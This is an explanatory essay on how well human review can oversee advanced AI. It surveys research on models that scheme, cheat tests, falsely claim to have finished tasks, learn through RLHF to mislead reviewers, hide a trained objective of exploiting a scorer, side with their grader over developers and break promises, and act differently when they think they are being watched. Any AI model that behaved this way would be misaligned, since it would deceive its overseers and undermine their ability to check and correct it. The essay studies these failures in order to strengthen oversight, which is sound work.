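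People can judge outputs by reading the research themselves, splitting it into smaller pieces or getting help from other AI systems, as in the scalable oversight experiments. Carlsmith doubts that these methods will always be enough. He thinks a huge team of casual online workers would struggle to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and heard AI systems debate it. Experts might struggle in the same way with superhuman research. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with research at the level of top human experts, which should be easier to judge, but those experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good.

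Judging the process means using an AI's behaviour on tasks people can check to predict its behaviour on tasks they can't. Researchers can test the AI in many situations and study its internal workings. If it correctly solves 980 of 1,000 problems with known solutions, that is good evidence about how it will do on similar problems. It is little evidence about how it will do on an open question in AI safety, unless the AI approaches that question in the same way. The evidence could also be misleading if the AI is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate), because it would then have a reason to do well on every problem that people can check.

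Carlsmith is most optimistic about what he calls empirical alignment research, where people can test a claim with further experiments, as they do in biology or physics. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as devising an overall safety strategy, where people can judge the work only by thinking and arguing about it. Long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that people have a weaker record of judging work this way.

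He proposes automating the empirical work first. Automated researchers could then run large numbers of experiments on oversight methods and on models' internal workings, which would help people decide when to trust AI with conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that this stage doesn't require major conceptual advances. But he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk.

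### When approval doesn't show correctness

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that people could badly misjudge whether the next model would cause serious harm, even if the AI doing the research isn't scheming. They can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause such harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then decide what the results imply. The paper calls this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear test of success and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval therefore doesn't show that the answer is correct.

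Training an AI on human approval can leave behind the errors that are hardest to catch. Suppose an AI's research contains 100 errors, 50 that reviewers always notice and 50 that they never notice. Training might remove 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. Reviewers would then catch only 9% of the errors (5 of 55), down from 50%. The work would look much better to them, and they would have no sign of the same 50 errors they had missed before.

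A related problem arises when people combine results. Suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Ten AI-written papers then report favourable results, each of which is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to one piece of evidence, it falls only to 11%. Every paper could have reported its own results correctly, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time could approve all ten without noticing the shared assumption.

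Human researchers also make errors and share assumptions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. According to the paper, science usually recovers from such mistakes because later work exposes them. In alignment research, the first clear sign of a mistake might be a dangerous model already in use.

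The paper predicts that AI research could contain more undetected errors than human research, but it doesn't measure this. It cites evidence that current models often mislead people on hard tasks. For example, when given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. But people were able to detect these failures, and the paper acknowledges that many are still fairly easy to catch.

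Since approval isn't a reliable guide on these tasks, the paper describes two ways forward. Developers can train AI on easier tasks and try to predict how it will behave on the harder ones, or they can improve people's ability to judge the harder ones. These roughly match Carlsmith's judgements of process and output.

The main disagreement is over how much experiments can settle. Carlsmith expects people to evaluate empirical alignment research about as well as other experimental science, but the paper argues that even a routine experiment involves many small judgements, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer might not think to look for it.

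Researchers could test part of this dispute by hiding a known fault in a model and asking AI systems to assess its safety. They could then count how often human reviewers approve an assessment that wrongly clears the model.

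## How far professional review predicts oversight of advanced AI

The record of radiologists, lawyers and insurance doctors often serves as a warning about more capable AI. Spelled out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Trained professionals who face liability for their mistakes let many AI errors through.
2. People who oversee more capable AI will have more output to check and less of an advantage over it in knowledge.
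3. Their approval will therefore catch too few errors for anyone to rely on it.

### Do the premises hold?

Professionals let many errors through in some settings. Physicians missed two thirds of the errors that Biro and colleagues put into draft messages. But the AI's wrong predictions misled pathologists in the lung trial only 10% of the time, and in the MASAI trial AI-supported reading found more cancers than standard reading. Liability also varies, since an insurer's doctor who signs a wrong denial risks much less than a lawyer who cites an invented case in a court filing. Because the results vary so much, the record supports a claim about advanced AI only if the causes of the failures would also be present when people oversee advanced AI.

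The prediction that output will increase is well supported in fields where anyone may submit work. Naito cites research in which scientists who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times November's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. But an AI company that oversees its own models is more like a hospital than a patent office, because it controls how much work reaches its reviewers. If its reviewers fall behind, the company can run the models less. Whether it would do so while competitors pressed ahead depends on its incentives.

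Better AI may not need less checking. Naito argues that the total number of errors still rises if the volume of output grows faster than the error rate falls. Better output can also create more work, because each accepted result may require someone to revise a treatment plan or patch a program.

Knowing less than the AI doesn't make supervision impossible either. As yondonfu points out in *Supervising unreliable experts*, companies routinely supervise specialists who know more than their managers. They use peer review, exercises in which colleagues look for flaws in a plan, and reviews of past projects, and managers gradually learn to ask better questions. These methods mostly depend on another expert of similar ability or on results that everyone can see. For example, a hospital board that can't read scans can still count the cancers that turn up later. If an AI knew more than every human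 expert, its overseers would have no human peer to consult and would have to rely on results or on other AI systems.

Whether approval catches too few errors depends on how much damage a missed one does. Suppose a committee reviews ten models, each with a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault. If it catches half of such faults, the chance that at least one gets through is 40%. If it catches 90%, the chance is still almost 10%. Either catch rate is useful when staff can repair the damage the following week, but even the lower risk may be unacceptable if nobody can repair it.

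### Four reasons why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss errors for at least four reasons, each with a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No time | Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per PXDX denial | More reviewers or fewer items |
| No access to the evidence | Those doctors saw no patient records, according to former employees | Access to the records |
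| No reason to object | UnitedHealth allegedly expected staff to stay within 1% of the software's prediction | Penalties for missed errors and protection for staff who object |
| No ability to recognize the error | Recchia's freelancers had time, outside sources and a cash bonus, but did no better than accepting all of GPT-4's answers | Training or better tools, if any exist |

Most of the failures in court records and insurance files come from a lack of time, evidence or motive. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers could recognize a false quotation, since the firm sent the judge a list of corrections within days. An insurer could let its doctors open patients' files and give them five minutes to read each one, which would cost money but wouldn't require more capable doctors.

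The mammogram experiments are harder to classify. The readers tested by Taib and colleagues could recognize most of the tumours, but often missed them when the software left them unmarked. A better workflow might reduce this automation bias, but having radiologists judge first made little difference in the heatmap experiment, so money and rules may not be enough.

An experiment could separate the four causes by removing them one at a time. Suppose reviewers working under normal conditions catch 40 of 100 planted errors. They catch 55 when they have as much time as they want, 75 when they also have the full records, and 85 when they also earn a bonus for each error. The researchers then point to each of the remaining 15 and ask whether it is a mistake. If the reviewers recognize ten of them, they could confirm those errors but not find them, and software that flags suspicious passages might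 help. The last five are errors they can't recognize even when someone shows them. (The order affects the results, since extra time is worth little to someone with no records to read.)

Concern about advanced AI centres on errors like those last 15, especially the last five. A laboratory can give its reviewers more time and every document it has. But if the work is beyond their ability, the extra time may only make them more confident in a wrong answer, as it did with Recchia's freelancers.

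The record of professional review therefore provides little evidence about the central worry in overseeing advanced AI. It is better evidence on whether organizations fix the problems they know how to fix. Cigna could have paid for longer reviews, and Sullivan & Cromwell could have made sure that its lawyers followed its rules. An AI company in a hurry to release a model may also leave such problems unfixed.

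### Advantages that AI overseers could have

Overseers of advanced AI could spend much more on each decision than many professional reviewers can. Cigna expected to save about $135 each time it denied the nerve test, which limited what a review was worth to the company. An AI company could assign 20 specialists to one release decision for a month, or about 3,200 hours. If the extra hours help reviewers catch more errors, professional review is too pessimistic a guide. The company could test this by giving several groups the same planted faults and different amounts of time. If the catch rate climbs from 50% after ten hours to 90% after a hundred, funding matters a great deal, but if it levels off at 55%, the reviewers lack something other than time.

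Carlsmith argues that companies have a commercial incentive to get better at evaluating AI's work, because difficulty in judging it slows adoption in many valuable fields. But he warns that the solutions could come too late if AI speeds up its own development before it transforms other sciences.

Overseers might also make a few decisions a year instead of thousands. A committee that reviews four models a year won't suffer the fatigue of a user who answers 200 permission requests a day. But this helps less than it might seem, because each of the committee's decisions depends on thousands of smaller judgements by staff and software, and the final report may not reveal a mistake in one of them. To check for such mistakes, a second team could rebuild a sample of past reports from the raw data without seeing the original conclusions. The more often the two teams disagree, the less the committee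 gains from making few decisions.

A model is also easier to test than a patient. Overseers can copy it, give it the same task thousands of times, change one detail and examine its internal workings. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, overseers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 runs. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but Anthropic warns that a model may act differently if it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

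An exercise at Anthropic gives some idea of what such testing can achieve. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in an automated scoring system and to conceal this. Three teams discovered the hidden objective. The fourth, which did not, could only send the model questions, while the others could also study its training data and internal workings, so access probably mattered. Four teams are too few to give a catch rate, but Sheshadri and colleagues have released a similar model for others to test. Repeating the exercise with many teams and different hidden faults would show how much the extra access helps.

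AI checkers could help with errors that people can't recognize, and they may improve along with the systems they check. In tests on real coding problems, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* found that a weak AI judge became less reliable when it had more candidate answers to choose from, while a stronger judge stayed significantly more reliable. But Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share many of their errors. A company could use tasks with known answers to measure what share of each new model's errors its best checker misses. If that share rises from one generation to the next, the checkers are not keeping up with the models, but if it stays level, professional review is too pessimistic a guide on this point.

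### Advantages that professionals already have

Professionals can usually do the task they are checking. A radiologist who distrusts an AI draft, for example, can ignore it and read the scan. People overseeing an AI with superhuman abilities would often be unable to do the task themselves, so in this respect professional review makes oversight of advanced AI look easier than it would be.

Comparing reviewers with different levels of expertise would give some idea of how much this matters. In the study by Shen and colleagues, senior radiologists caught far more of the planted errors than residents did. An AI company could measure catch rates the same way on problems with known answers, using reviewers ranging from novices to leading experts. It would be reassuring if catch rates fell only gently as expertise decreased, though someone would still have to extrapolate from those results to problems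 that no human can solve.

Professionals also often learn the right answer later. MASAI's researchers waited two years for missed cancers to appear, and a court may reject a false citation within weeks. These answers let reviewers learn and make it possible to estimate how much they miss, though they come too late for the first patient or client. People who judge whether a powerful model is safe may not learn whether they were right until the model does harm.

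A laboratory could record each conclusion that its reviewers approve and whether later evidence confirmed or refuted it. If evidence settles 80% of these conclusions within a year, the reviewers can learn from their mistakes much as doctors do. The laboratory has little basis for claiming that its reviewers catch any particular share of errors if only 5% are settled in that time and those are the easiest ones.

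Most professional errors affect one patient or one lawsuit. A missed cancer can be fatal, but it doesn't make the next patient's scan harder to read. PXDX is a partial exception because one wrong entry in its list could cause thousands of wrong denials, but Cigna could correct the list and pay the claims.

If an AI helps to build and check its successor, a fault could spread to later models. If each sound model had a 95% chance of producing a sound successor, the chance that the next five generations were all sound would be about 77%. Here too, the professions look safer than advanced AI might be. A company could estimate the difference by pretending that an approved result was wrong and timing how long staff take to find and reverse every decision that relied on it.

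### Training on human approval

Developers typically train a mammogram tool on images with known diagnoses, so radiologists' agreement with the tool doesn't affect its training. Many chatbots, by contrast, have gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. But the chatbots in the professional studies hadn't been trained on feedback from the doctors and lawyers who reviewed their drafts. If AI companies train models on their overseers' approval, the models may learn to make errors that those overseers miss.

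*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small open models. One model answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs. The researchers trained each model against an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the questions, they tried two scorers, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and one based on general chatbot ratings. For the programs, they used whether the code passed its two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

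People then judged the models' output from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who checked answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students who checked programs had ten minutes. They earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, scorer based on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
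| Questions, scorer based on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. With the scorer based on similar answers, the share of errors that reviewers caught fell from 59% to 35%. Guessing between the two answers would have caught about half, so the arguments left reviewers doing worse than chance.

The reviewers tried at least as hard after the models were trained as before. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the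 first one. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its output was actually correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

### What the critics found

The question-answering results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scorer wasn't given the story, so it couldn't assess whether an answer was correct. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and sounding convincing was almost the only way to earn a higher score.

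Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, the questions with the general scorer. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. They didn't repeat the part with human reviewers, so it is unknown whether the newer model's remaining wrong answers also became more convincing to reviewers.

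The programming result holds up better. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also agree that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately kept the stories from the scorer, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Their original paper didn't explain this. The experiment is poor evidence about training in which raters can see everything they need, but better evidence about training on approval from raters who can't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves mathematically that deception is one of two ways RLHF can go wrong when the people giving feedback see only part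 of what happened. Missing evidence can thus do more damage during training than in an ordinary review, because the model may learn to exploit it.

An AI can produce misleading work without any training on approval. In experiments with AI judges, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* found that an AI told to fool the judge did not score higher, but choosing the highest-scoring of many honest answers was enough to select ones the judge overrated. A lawyer who asks for 50 drafts and signs the most persuasive one runs a similar risk.

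Updating a scorer with real outcomes can limit the damage from training a model against it. In another experiment from *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, a model trained against a fixed scorer earned increasingly high scores while its true performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the scorer with real results for 10% of the outputs, true performance ended up six times as high as with the fixed scorer.

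For these reasons, professional review is too optimistic a guide to oversight of advanced AI, though by how much is still uncertain. The most informative next step would be to repeat the experiment by Wen and colleagues with current models, complete evidence and expert reviewers. If the share of errors that experts catch fell from 80% before the model's training to 75% after it, the effect would be minor, but a fall to 50% would mean that an estimate based on today's professionals is much too high.

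### Models that side with their grader

A model trained for high scores may also learn to work out what is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its output during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) made models believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers wanted.

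The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leaders preferred double ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured:

pull of the grader = how often a style appears when the grader wants it − how often it appears when only the leaders want it

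A large positive result means the model sides with the grader. The choice of quotation marks has no right answer, so there is no more reason to follow one side than the other.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model increased during training. Two of the four main sets showed a clear increase, and the evidence from the other two was mixed. The model's choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

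In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The late-stage model broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when it had learned the reverse. For the early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of what the grader supposedly preferred therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A test that tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports gave a similar pattern.

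The late-stage model broke its promise about as often when it believed the grader wanted results as it had before it saw any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty, however, made it keep its word. A laboratory that tested such a model with an obvious honesty check might therefore see good behaviour that wouldn't continue elsewhere.

The study is limited as evidence about human oversight because the models had no safety training and the grader was software, not a person approving the work. The method can also be wrong about whom a model favours. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users, the results on three of four sets of tasks suggested that the model slightly favoured the grader.

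A mammogram tool makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is checking, so professional review of such tools can't show how well oversight would work if an advanced model behaved better when it expected a check. In that case, a catch rate measured with planted errors or in a supervised trial wouldn't apply to the model's unsupervised work. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which more varied training could make this problem worse.

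Overseers can read the model's written reasoning, a source of evidence that a radiologist lacks. The o3 models discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts in tests designed to reveal this tendency, and the late-stage model often stated explicitly that it was choosing to break the promise. But written reasoning doesn't reveal everything. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, when neither the task nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

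Watching a model may not reveal how much its behaviour depends on being checked, because watching is a form of checking. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that any test of behaviour has to change what the model believes about its oversight. AI companies could run the promise test on each new model before and after safety training, and add versions in which the model believes that a human reviewer will see its work, or that nobody will. Measurements from supervised work are a fair guide to unsupervised work if the difference between the versions stays close to zero, but not if it is anywhere near 78 percentage points.
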